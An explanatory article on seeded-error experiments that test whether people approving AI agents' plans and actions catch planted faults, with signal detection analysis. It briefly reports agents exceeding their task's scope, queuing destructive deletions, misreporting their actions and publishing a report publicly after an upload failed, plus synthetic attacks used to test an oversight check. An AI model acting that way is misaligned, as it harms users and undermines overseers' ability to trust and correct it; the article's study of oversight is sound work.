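# Seeded-error experiments: do people who approve AI agents' actions catch the faulty ones?

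## What a seeded-error experiment tests

A seeded-error experiment measures how well people check the work of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps by acting on software, files or websites. Experimenters plant mistakes in what an agent plans, does or delivers, and show it to reviewers, who check it and can approve or reject it. They then count how many of the mistakes the reviewers catch before approving. Because the experimenters planted the mistakes, they know the right response to every item in advance.

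Lawmakers and software companies both rely on such reviewers. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems, and many agents ask their users for permission as they work. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it. Seeded-error experiments test error detection, which the paper lists as one way oversight can work, alongside taking over from a failing system and relying on a system only where it performs well.

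### Plans, actions and results

Suppose a user asks an agent for two tickets to a local museum on Saturday. The agent first writes a plan, which lists the steps it proposes to take: open the museum's website, pick the date, put two tickets in the basket and pay. As it works through these steps in a browser, the user's screen shows a growing trace, which is a record of the agent's steps, its reasons and screenshots of the pages it visited. Before paying, the agent stops and shows a permission prompt, a request to approve or refuse one action. The user clicks "approve" and the agent reports success, but the tickets are for Sunday.

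*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to introduce Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that lets users edit the plan, approve irreversible actions and check the final answer. The wrong day looks different at each of these approval points.

A wrong date may not be visible in the plan, because "Pick the date" is a sound step and the agent makes the mistake later, when it clicks on the calendar. The plan does expose a wrong approach, such as going to a reseller instead of the museum's own site, before the agent has done anything. The permission prompt comes at the last moment when a refusal still saves the money. But it shows a single action, and if it gives only the price and the seller, the user has to go back through the trace to find the date. After the purchase, the user can read the ticket itself, but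 the mistake has already cost money, and the user may well read the agent's summary instead. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' sessions, the agent's log listed three items added to a shopping cart, and the participant believed it, although the cart in the browser held two.

Approving actions is only part of supervising an agent. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) also set limits for their agents before giving them any work and watched them while they ran. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with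 5% for new users. An experiment that records only approvals and rejections doesn't measure how well these users notice problems while watching an agent work.

### Why approval logs cannot measure oversight

An agent's maker can count approvals without running an experiment, but the counts alone don't show how carefully users check the agent's actions. Anthropic's August post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts and reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic took the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex, though it granted that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If nearly all the commands are safe, a perfectly attentive user will also approve nearly all of them, which makes the 97% figure much weaker evidence of carelessness.

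The difficulty is one of arithmetic. Call the share of items that contain an error the prevalence, the share of faulty items that reviewers reject the catch rate, and the share of sound items that they reject the false-alarm rate. Then

rejection rate = prevalence × catch rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate

A log gives the left side of the equation but none of the three quantities on the right. For example, users might reject 30 of 1,000 prompts, which matches Anthropic's 3%. If 10 of the 1,000 prompts were for faulty commands, the log would look the same whether the 30 rejections included all 10 (a catch rate of 100%) or none of them (a catch rate of zero).

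The 39% figure has the same gap, because people also send plans back for reasons unrelated to faults. Several of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants used the planning stage to add their preferences. A reviewer who objects often isn't necessarily good at finding faults, either. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026), the reviewer was an AI system that raised 508 findings in 111 reports, and 75 of the findings were serious enough to block the work. Without a known set of defects to compare against, the researchers could not say how many findings were real defects or how many defects the reviewer had missed.

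Changes in the approval rate over time are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a rate of 93%. The rise to 97% could have happened because users grew wearier, because the agent proposed fewer bad commands, or because the prompts people still see changed. By the August count, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. From 14 August, an automatic check replaced the prompts by default in new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, so the set of prompts people see changed again.

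Users' own accounts give limited evidence of how carefully they check. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners about permission prompts. They found that 47.7% said they read the prompts carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. All three habits look the same in a log, and even a careful reader can miss the fault. People may also misjudge their own habits. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Several did not realise that they had stopped checking until an output clashed with what they expected.

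### The basic experiment

The log doesn't show which items were faulty, so the experimenters start by preparing a set of items, some sound and some faulty, and recording which are which. The items can be plans, single actions or finished pieces of work.

For plans, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) used five office-style writing tasks, each with an AI-generated plan and a draft that followed from it. Two of the plans were sound. Of the other three, one had an incorrect step, one was missing a step, and one had a set of irrelevant extra steps. For actions, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) used a scripted simulation of a day with 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. For results, Dissanayake and colleagues gave each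 participant six small Python tasks and a coding agent that did the programming. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the checks the reviewer could see in two, and contained a silent defect, an error that passes those checks, in the other two.

The experimenters then show the items to the reviewers, without marking the faulty ones, and record each decision. The type of decision varies between studies. Yan's participants allowed or blocked an action. Ghosh and colleagues had participants rate how ready the plan and draft were and write down any problems they saw. Dissanayake and colleagues counted a silent defect as caught only if the participant repaired it before handing in the code, which is a stricter standard than noticing a problem.

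The last step is to compare every decision with the key. There are four possible outcomes, and *EduPanel* (2026), a study of a system in which three AI agents assess teaching videos, reports figures for all four. Experts rated how much they agreed with the system's outputs, some of which contained planted errors. The researchers counted a low agreement score as a rejection.

| | Reviewer rejects or corrects | Reviewer approves |
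|---|---|---|
| **Faulty item** | Hit (44% in *EduPanel*) | Miss, or overreliance (56%) |
| **Sound item** | False alarm (10%) | Correct approval (90%) |

Each row adds up to 100%, because the catch rate uses only the faulty items and the false-alarm rate only the sound ones. A catch rate means little on its own, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Signal detection theory therefore separates sensitivity, the ability to tell faulty items from sound ones, from the criterion, the amount of evidence a reviewer needs before rejecting. The experts gave 312 ratings on planted errors and 960 on correct outputs. Without the key identifying the planted errors, a log of these ratings would have shown only that the experts rejected roughly 18% of what they saw.

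The *EduPanel* results depend on the researchers' choice to count disagreement with a planted error as a catch. Experts who disagreed often left their own assessment of the video unchanged. They revised 21% of their ratings where the system was wrong and 17% where it was right. If the researchers had counted revisions instead, the catch rate would have fallen by half and the difference between faulty and sound items would have nearly disappeared.

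In Yan's experiment, participants whose approval was required for every action let through 96 of 238 overreaching ones, a catch rate of about 60%. They also approved most of the required actions, so they were not refusing everything. Calling the overreaching actions faulty is a judgement, though. Yan counted an action as faulty if it lay outside the original request, and a participant who approved one may have overlooked that or been happy for the agent to do it. There is less doubt about errors of fact, such as a ticket for the wrong day.

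### What seeding gains, and its main weakness

The alternative is to wait for natural errors, which the agent makes on its own. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues began this way, with 12 people using Magentic-UI on live websites. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. The most common error was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants who met this error noticed it, which is a catch rate of half, but from only six people. Other participants met different errors. One discovered that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State only by watching at the right moment. Some participants changed the task partway, so the researchers had to adjust their definition of a correct answer. One person noticed that a recipe search had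 returned only five of six dishes but accepted the result as good enough.

Planting errors lets experimenters give every reviewer the same fault in the same place. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), machine-learning researchers searched for errors in an AI-generated paper after the experimenters had inserted 36 of them. Only some of the researchers had an AI auditing tool. Everyone received the same corrupted paper and code, so a difference between the groups can't be due to one group having easier errors.

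Seeding also helps when real errors are scarce. When Anthropic tested an automatic reviewer for Claude Code, it could collect only 52 real cases of the agent overstepping its instructions, compared with 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. Some of the 52 were on file because an employee had refused the action, so the collection cannot show how many such actions people miss. Planted errors also don't have to do any damage. In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the dangerous command was only text in a prompt and never ran.

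The idea is older than AI agents. By the 1970s, software engineers were planting bugs in programs to estimate how many real ones testers had missed. They reasoned that testers who found half of the planted bugs had probably found about half of the others too. Airport security services similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage.

The reasoning about bugs holds only if the planted ones are as hard to find as the rest. This is the method's main weakness, because planted errors may be of a different kind from real ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran AI review tools on them. The best tool caught 71, but Litvak notes that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers. All seven errors that every tool missed were deletions from a paper, so a set with more deletions might well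 have produced lower scores. The human experts in *EduPanel* were also uneven, catching 51% of the planted false positives and 40% of the false negatives.

An experiment can also use real past mistakes instead of injected ones. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) describes an evaluation on defects from the documented history of real software, and calls these more realistic than injected defects. The correct answers are known, but the sample leaves out defects that nobody ever found.

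Planted errors are also far more frequent than real ones are likely to be. Three of the five plans in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment contained faults, as did four of the six programs that Dissanayake and colleagues' agent delivered and 7 of Yan's 18 actions. A Claude Code user who answers permission prompts all day may go a long time without seeing a dangerous one. Someone who finds a fault in every second item has more reason to keep looking than this user does, so a laboratory catch rate may overstate what the same person would catch at work.

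## How errors are chosen and planted

The kind of error experimenters plant matters as much as the number, because a reviewer who would never approve deleting a database may well approve booking a ticket for the wrong day. Experimenters can write a flaw into a plan, replay a real run that failed, alter the text of a permission prompt, or set up the agent's environment to induce a mistake. These methods produce different errors, and each has a weakness.

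### Writing the flaw into a plan

The most direct method is to decide on a flaw and have a language model write an item that contains it, such as a plan to buy museum tickets that never checks whether the museum is open that day. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Babysitting AI Agents* to produce short stories about agent failures. For each of 23 kinds of failure, they gave the model 10 to 15 real complaints from Reddit and had it write three scenarios of about 150 words each. They then checked that each scenario showed the intended failure, and asked people outside the team whether it was clear and believable.

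Such checks are necessary because a model may add a second flaw, correct the intended one later on, or make it too obvious. In their plan-review experiment, Ghosh and colleagues avoided obvious mistakes by designing flaws that could plausibly come from a misread request or incomplete reasoning. They also prepared every plan and draft in advance, so all participants saw the same ones.

However, each draft in that experiment followed its plan faithfully, so every flaw in the plan reappeared in the draft. Participants therefore had two chances to spot each flaw, and never saw an error that arose only during the work. Real agents can carry out a sound plan badly or recover from a poor one.

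### Replaying real failures

Experimenters can collect runs in which an agent really failed instead of inventing errors. After their sessions on live websites, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran two studies with finished runs of Magentic-UI. The tasks came from AssistantBench, a set of web research questions with known answers. In the last study, each participant judged eight runs, half of which had ended in a wrong answer.

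These errors are real, but they are not a random sample of the agent's mistakes. The researchers preferred tasks that a reviewer could not check from a single screenshot, which probably made the errors harder to find. For the first of the two studies, they also kept only questions with a clearly right or wrong answer, which removed many of the disputes that reviewers face in practice. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o in one study and GPT-5 in the next, and errors recorded from one model may differ from those a newer model makes.

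A simulation gives more control. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) recreated three failures they had seen in real agents. A shopping agent failed to replace an out-of-stock item, an image editor selected the wrong area and so failed to remove an object, and an agent playing a cooking game went to the wrong ingredient. The researchers could move a failure to an earlier or later step without changing anything else. For each of the 48 participants, one trial in seven had no error, so that they would not expect one every time.

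The study compared checking only at the end of a task with checking at scheduled points along the way, and the result depended on where the error was. Scheduled checks cut completion time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. If the researchers had placed every error near the end, they would have concluded that scheduled checks waste time.

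### Changing only the text of a prompt

Some errors are too dangerous to let an agent commit, so in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the experimenters changed only the text of one permission prompt per session to show a clearly dangerous command.

The weakness of this method is that the swapped-in command may not fit the session around it. Real dangerous commands often arise from the task. In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. A reviewer following that session would have seen a reason for the action, even if a bad one, whereas a swapped-in command can have no apparent reason and so be easier to notice. On the other hand, the testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work.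 The first effect would raise the catch rate and the second would lower it, and the experiment cannot separate them.

### Putting a trap in the environment

Experimenters can also change the agent's environment instead of the agent itself. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites modelled on popular shops, social networks and video services. Each site contained one dark pattern, a design that manipulates users into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked consent box.

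The researchers tested six agents on the sites and chose the one that did best, OpenAI's Operator, for an experiment with 22 people. Each participant did eight of the tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight by watching a recording. Participants could pause the recording, let it continue to signal approval, or skip the task to signal disagreement. The researchers varied the order of tasks and conditions between participants and counted how often people avoided each manipulation.

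| Manipulative design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Extra item slipped into the basket | 70% | 100% |
| Harmful option selected by default | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded consent question | 46% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Relevant information disguised | 20% | 33% |
| Optional registration made to look compulsory | 40% | 25% |
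| Misleading claims about what others chose | 100% | 91% |

Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their full table shows improvement in 10. In four others, everyone avoided the manipulation in both conditions, and in the remaining two, the supervisors did worse. Each percentage is based on about 11 people, so one person changes it by about nine points.

Much of the improvement may also have come from Operator rather than its supervisors. When it worked without supervision in the first phase, Operator avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user in the other five tasks. If the recordings showed the same behaviour, participants could succeed in those 11 tasks by letting the video play. In the five where Operator asked, average avoidance rose from about 33% when people worked alone to 54% when they supervised, so supervisors still fell for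 nearly half of those manipulations.

Part of the gain came from caution. Participants often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. The researchers counted this as avoiding the manipulation, so someone who stopped every task would have scored close to 100% without completing any. Every site contained a trap, so the experiment could not measure how often participants would have stopped a task when nothing was wrong. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when supervising the agent, compared with 59% when working alone, so by their own account they had not become better at recognising it. Several said they had looked only at the item the agent picked.

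The advantage of traps is that any resulting error is the agent's own. But the experimenters cannot be sure that the agent will fall for them, and a better agent will do so less often. Recordings show every supervisor the same agent behaviour, but supervisors cannot take over the browser to correct it.

### Kinds of error and what agents really get wrong

An error's type determines what a reviewer has to look at or know in order to catch it.

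| Kind of error | Example | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Missing plan step | The plan never checks whether the museum is open | An idea of what a complete plan contains |
| Wrong plan step | The plan takes the opening hours from an old travel blog | Knowledge of reliable sources |
| Superfluous plan step | The plan adds a comparison of nearby restaurants | The original request |
| Misordered plan steps | The plan pays before it checks the date | The way the steps depend on each other |
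| Mismatch between reported and executed action | The log gives 4 July, but the agent selected 9 July | The screenshot as well as the log |
| Unstated assumption | The agent calculates a price for non-residents without asking | The user's own circumstances |
| Action outside the task's scope | Asked for read-only access to billing, the agent reaches for full administrative control | The limits of the request |
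| Destructive action | The agent queues deletions that would wipe out running jobs | Knowledge of what the command affects |

The four kinds of plan error follow Ghosh and colleagues' categories, although none of their tasks contained misordered steps. The other four examples come from real agents. Zhou and colleagues saw the wrong date in a travel-planning task, and found that such mismatches were the most frequent agent error in their preliminary study with eight people. The last two are from Anthropic, whose automatic check stopped both actions.

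An agent's assumptions can be inconsistent as well as hidden. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues noticed that Magentic-UI treated the user as a Washington resident when it looked up prices for the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page. It treated the same user as a non-resident for the Seattle Aquarium, where residents have to tick a box. In both cases it did what was easier, and a reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would have found nothing wrong.

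To compare such lists with the errors agents make unprompted, Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and extracted 6,623 reports of agents handling a task badly. The reports included several of the planted kinds: departures from the agreed plan or the expected course (11.5%), false accounts of what the agent had done (10.3%), and actions beyond the task's scope (7.5%). Badly made plans accounted for only 1.8%. The most common complaint, at 15.4%, was that the agent kept running without making progress. This can happen even if no single step is wrong, so an experiment in which people approve or reject single items can't test for it.

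These shares do not measure how often the failures happen. People post about what they noticed and found worth telling, and the researchers excluded cases where the agent couldn't do the task. When they showed the failure scenarios to 73 experienced users and asked which ones they had experienced, the answers had almost no correlation with the Reddit ranking (0.03). Experimenters therefore can't make a set of errors realistic just by copying the proportions on Reddit.

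The same users rated how serious each category of failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They tended to rate the more serious categories as harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories. These are opinions from 14 to 17 people per category, not measured catch rates. If the opinions are right, experimenters who plant easily noticed errors will mostly learn about the less serious ones.

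Unlike ordinary mistakes, planted attacks can also be more malicious than anything an agent would do unprompted. Anthropic said this about Claude when it had the AI safety company Apollo Research insert synthetic attacks into real coding sessions to test its automatic check. It warned readers not to treat the check's miss rate on these attacks as its miss rate in real use. The same warning applies when the reviewer is a person.

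### The same players, different errors

Results from a browser game published in 2026 give an idea of how much the choice of error can matter. Players approve or deny an AI coding agent's commands against the clock, and lose points both for approving threats and for blocking safe commands. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, by the game's author, analyses about 409,000 decisions from over 40,000 plays.

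| Kind of threat | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Obviously destructive commands | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system's settings | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running untrusted code | 33.4% |
| Scope violations, such as reading stored passwords | 35.0% |

This is a hobby project, not a controlled study. The players chose to take part, had nothing real to lose and knew they were looking for threats, which made up about 34% of the commands. The individual catch rates are therefore weak evidence of how people would perform with a real agent. The differences between the four rates are more informative, since all four come from the same pool of players under the same rules. Players caught 88% of destructive commands but only 65% of scope violations, so the game's overall catch rate depended on which kinds of threat it included. Catch rates varied even more between individual commands, and players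 approved the most-missed of the 37 threats 64.7% of the time.

Players may have caught destructive commands at a high rate partly because they tended to refuse anything that deletes files. They also blocked a routine command for clearing old build files 45% of the time. An experimenter who included obvious deletions among the threats but no harmless deletions among the safe commands would mistake some of this suspicion for skill at telling threats from safe commands.

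### Inserted and natural bugs

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI compared planted and natural errors while training an AI critic to find faults in code written by ChatGPT. The planted errors were subtle bugs that paid contractors inserted into ChatGPT's code. The natural errors were ChatGPT's own bugs, which human raters had found earlier while grading its answers. The planted bugs were harder for people to catch and, on average, more severe.

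Both sets of bugs were unusual, so this result does not rule out the worry that planted errors are too easy. The contractors worked with an AI critic and were asked to check that it missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. Every natural bug was one that somebody had already caught. The comparison left out natural bugs that nobody had caught, which certainly existed, since the trained critic went on to find hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated as flawless. The comparison shows that bugs made to be subtle are harder than natural bugs that people have noticed, but not how either set compares with the natural bugs that people miss.

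The choice of bug set also affected the main result. Raters preferred the AI's critiques to those written by people more than 80% of the time on the inserted bugs, but 63% of the time on the natural ones. Testing on inserted bugs alone would therefore have overstated the AI's advantage on ChatGPT's ordinary mistakes.

### Checking the answer key

A planted error is useful only if the experimenters can show that it is an error. In OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, McAleese and colleagues had each contractor insert a bug into code and immediately describe it as if they had found it in a code review. The same contractor then compared several critiques of the altered code and, according to the paper, could easily tell whether each had caught the bug. Raters who saw the written description also agreed with each other more than those who did not.

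Edits can leave telltale traces, such as a change of style in the middle of a program. To test for this, the researchers trained models to distinguish altered code from untouched code. Small models did poorly, which suggests that the edits were not obvious, though larger models did better.

Experimenters also need to check the supposedly sound items. If ChatGPT's "flawless" answers contained hundreds of errors, an experimenter who assumes an agent's unaltered output is correct will accidentally count some faulty items as sound. A reviewer who catches one of these faults is then wrongly scored as raising a false alarm.

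Other items are hard to mark as right or wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had planned to classify runs as correct or incorrect, but realised during one of their studies that "insufficient information" was a reasonable verdict on some of them. Before the analysis, one of the researchers decided which tasks to accept it for. In Zhou and colleagues' preliminary study, an agent chose a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links, and participants could not say whether this was a mistake. In the browser game, 45.9% of players approved a command that displays a user's shell settings. The command leaks passwords if a developer keeps them in the settings file but is otherwise harmless, as scalex.dev acknowledges.

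For the hotel and the shell settings, the missing information is about the user. Whether the agent's action is right depends on what the user wants or how their computer is set up, and participants have to guess both. Experimenters can reduce the problem by telling participants the relevant facts, for example that they want the cheapest hotel or keep passwords in their settings file. They can also ask several qualified people to judge every item without time pressure before the experiment, and drop the items on which these people disagree. However, dropping those items removes the ambiguous cases in which a user's judgement may matter most.

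### Why many participants cannot make up for few errors

Ghosh and colleagues had 214 participants but planted only three errors, each in a different task: a wrong step in an analysis of product reviews, a missing step in a revision of meeting minutes, and superfluous steps in a news summary. If people caught the wrong step more often than the missing one, the reason could be the kind of error, the task, or the particular sentence that the experimenters wrote. The researchers acknowledge this limit. They set out to compare ways of reviewing a plan, not types of error, and that comparison was fair because all groups faced the same three errors. However, the result might not hold for other errors.

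The errors in an experiment are a sample from all the errors that the experimenters could have planted, just as the participants are a sample of possible reviewers. Suppose that n people each review k errors, and that some errors are easier to catch than others. Let τ be the standard deviation of the catch rate from one error to another, and let v be the average variance of a single catch-or-miss result for a given error. Leaving aside differences between people, the variance of the overall catch rate is roughly

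τ²/k + v/(nk)

Recruiting more people shrinks only the second term. If the average catch rate is 50% and τ is 20 percentage points, v is about 0.21. With 214 people and three errors, the first term then contributes a standard error of about 12 points and the second about 2. Reducing the first term's contribution to 2 points would take about 100 errors, however many people took part.

Tang and colleagues made the opposite choice from Ghosh and colleagues, using 16 manipulations with only about 11 people per manipulation in each condition. Their results cover more kinds of manipulation, but the figure for any single one is unreliable. Experimenters can also prepare a large pool of errors and give each participant a few of them, as Mittal and colleagues did with their failure scenarios. Each participant rated five of the 23 categories and read one of three scenarios for each, and the researchers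 balanced the assignment so that every category got a similar number of ratings. The same design would work for catch rates, and it would let researchers estimate how much the errors differ in difficulty instead of assuming a value for τ.

### Deception and debriefing

Participants who know what an experiment measures will watch for it, so experimenters usually conceal something. Tang and colleagues did not tell participants that the study was about manipulative design. Their university's ethics board reviewed the study, and participants used fictional personal details so that a successful manipulation could not expose anyone's real data. Anthropic's testers knew that they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Besides withholding the purpose, Anthropic showed people a command that the agent had not proposed.

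Concealment can also fail during the experiment. After each task, participants in Tang and colleagues' study filled in a questionnaire about whether they had noticed manipulative design, then explained their decisions while watching a recording of the session. This gave them a strong hint about what to look for in later tasks, which may have raised the avoidance rates in both conditions.

Research ethics normally requires experimenters who deceive participants to debrief them afterwards, explaining what was hidden and why. In a seeded-error experiment, they should also say which items were faulty, since someone who accepted a wrong summary may otherwise go on believing it. A tester who approved a destructive command needs to know that it never ran, and a paid tester may also want to know whether the mistake will affect future work. Early participants could tell later ones about the planted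 errors, so experimenters have a reason to postpone the full explanation until the last session ends, but they can still tell each person straight away that no harm was done.

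## How detection is scored

A perfect catch rate may only mean that the reviewer rejects nearly everything. In the browser game about approving an agent's commands, scalex.dev found that 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. About four in ten of the perfect scores came from players who blocked a larger share of the safe commands, and some of these players blocked everything. Another 7% of players approved every command, so they never raised a false alarm.

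Even the 20.8% is hard to interpret, because the games were short. The average game had about ten decisions, three or four of them about threats. Someone who catches two threats in three on average will catch three in a row about 30% of the time.

Experimenters can tell whether reviewers reject items indiscriminately only if they include correct items and report how many of those were rejected. Litvak did not measure false positives when testing AI review tools, so the best tool, which caught 71 planted errors, may also have raised a handful of wrong objections or hundreds. According to the entry on signal detection theory in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, testing only one kind of item is a surprisingly common mistake.

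### Sensitivity and criterion

Reporting both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate solves part of the problem. But if both rates are higher for one reviewer than for another, they don't show who is better at telling faulty items from sound ones. Signal detection theory offers a way to work this out.

Suppose that every item leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Faulty items arouse more suspicion on average, but a sound plan can look odd and a faulty one can look fine, so the two groups overlap. The reviewer rejects any item above a certain level of suspicion. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average suspicion for faulty items and for sound ones. The criterion (c) is the level at which the reviewer starts rejecting, measured from the midpoint between those averages. The formulas are

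d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1.

Two hypothetical reviewers, A and B, both catch 80% of faulty items, but A wrongly rejects 10% of the sound items and B wrongly rejects 50%. For A, d′ = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12 and c = −½ (0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22. For B, d′ = 0.84 − 0 = 0.84 and c = −½ (0.84 + 0) = −0.42.

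| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| B | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| C | 84% | 16% | 1.99 | 0.00 |
| D | 98% | 50% | 2.05 | −1.03 |

A and B have the same catch rate, but A is much better at telling the items apart. B makes up for this by rejecting more readily, which gives a negative c. Reviewers C and D have the rates that OECS uses in an example about remembering faces. If half the items are faulty, C gets 84% of them right and D only 74%, yet their sensitivity is almost the same. D just needs less evidence before rejecting. (Some sources leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, as OECS does in two of its tables, and an eager rejecter then looks like a reluctant one.)

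The experts in *EduPanel* rejected 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. The same calculation gives them a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.7, so they missed many errors partly because they were reluctant to disagree with the system. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, they would have caught about 71% of the errors and rejected about 29% of the correct outputs.

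Rates of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite z. A common remedy, which *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses, is to add 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of items. A reviewer who rejects all of 10 faulty and 10 sound items then has a rejection rate of 10.5/11, or about 95%, for both. This gives a d′ of zero, meaning the reviewer doesn't distinguish faulty items from sound ones, and a c of −1.69, meaning a strong bias toward rejection.

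The correction can change d′ a great deal. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), one model spotted every AI-generated portrait, and the correction lowered its d′ from 5.50 to 3.41.

Small experiments with people have the same problem. In their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared an old and a new display of an agent's finished runs, and participants judged 24 faulty and 24 sound runs with each. Judging from the published figures, participants caught 13 of the 24 faulty runs with either display. They wrongly rejected two sound runs with the old display and none with the new one. After the correction, d′ is 1.4 for the old display and 2.2 for the new one, a large difference that comes from only two judgements.

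### Human oversight as signal detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed analysing human oversight in these terms and discussed how features of the task, the AI system and the person affect sensitivity and response bias (another name for the criterion). Separating the two is useful because problems with each call for different remedies. A reviewer who can't recognise a dangerous command needs training or better information, while one who recognises it but hesitates to object may only need clearer permission to refuse.

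*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) used the theory in an experiment with 290 people. Participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. One group had no AI help, three saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and the rest got tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. But the three groups that saw recommendations had a criterion 0.19 to 0.34 lower than the group without AI, so they needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different.

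Benk and Miller counted the presence of a theme as the signal, not an error by the AI, which limits what their results show about agent review. Their lower criterion means that people said "yes" to a theme more readily, but it doesn't show how readily they accepted wrong recommendations. Measuring that would require scoring wrong recommendations as the faulty items and right ones as the sound items.

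*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treated the AI's error as the signal, but its reviewers were five language models. The models checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews, and each faulty recommendation broke one of the user's requirements. Each recommendation came with a trace, and the researchers varied how detailed its claims of thorough checking were. As the claims grew more detailed, the models' accuracy fell from 80% to 70% because their false-alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%. They still caught at least 99% of the errors, and c moved from −0.94 to −1.58, so the drop in accuracy reflects a greater readiness to report errors rather than a loss of ability to detect them.

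Chen and colleagues conclude that the models had become more suspicious, not less able. The shift in c is clear, but with a catch rate so close to 100%, d′ depends heavily on the correction for extreme rates, so the study provides little evidence about small changes in sensitivity. It also had no human reviewers, who may react to a detailed trace by trusting it. A suspicious reviewer isn't necessarily a bad one, since the best criterion depends on how common errors are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

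### Where agent review strains the theory

The formulas assume that a reviewer's suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for faulty and sound items, and that the reviewer applies one fixed criterion. These assumptions may be a fair approximation for a permission prompt with a single command, but they are less convincing for a long trace, where reviewers have to look for the evidence.

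Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as noticing and interpreting cues until there is enough evidence to intervene. Someone reviewing a museum booking therefore decides both how long to look and how much evidence to require. If they never open the screenshot that shows the wrong date, they will miss the error even if they are good at spotting wrong dates. A low d′ would then partly reflect how little they looked.

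The browser game had three threats of this kind. Each command ran a script with an ordinary name, and the script's suspicious contents appeared only in the agent's history above the prompt. scalex.dev reports that players missed these threats 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other commands that sent data out or ran untrusted code. Players who read the history had strong evidence and those who skipped it had almost none, so players' suspicion of these commands probably did not follow a single bell curve.

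Long items can also contain several errors. If a booking has the wrong date and the wrong price, a reviewer who rejects it over the price gets credit for a catch even if they missed the wrong date. Scoring each error separately avoids this, as *DiscoveryAgent* could do with the 36 errors in its paper. But nobody can count the error-free places in a paper, so experimenters can't calculate a false-alarm rate or d′. They can still count wrong objections per paper.

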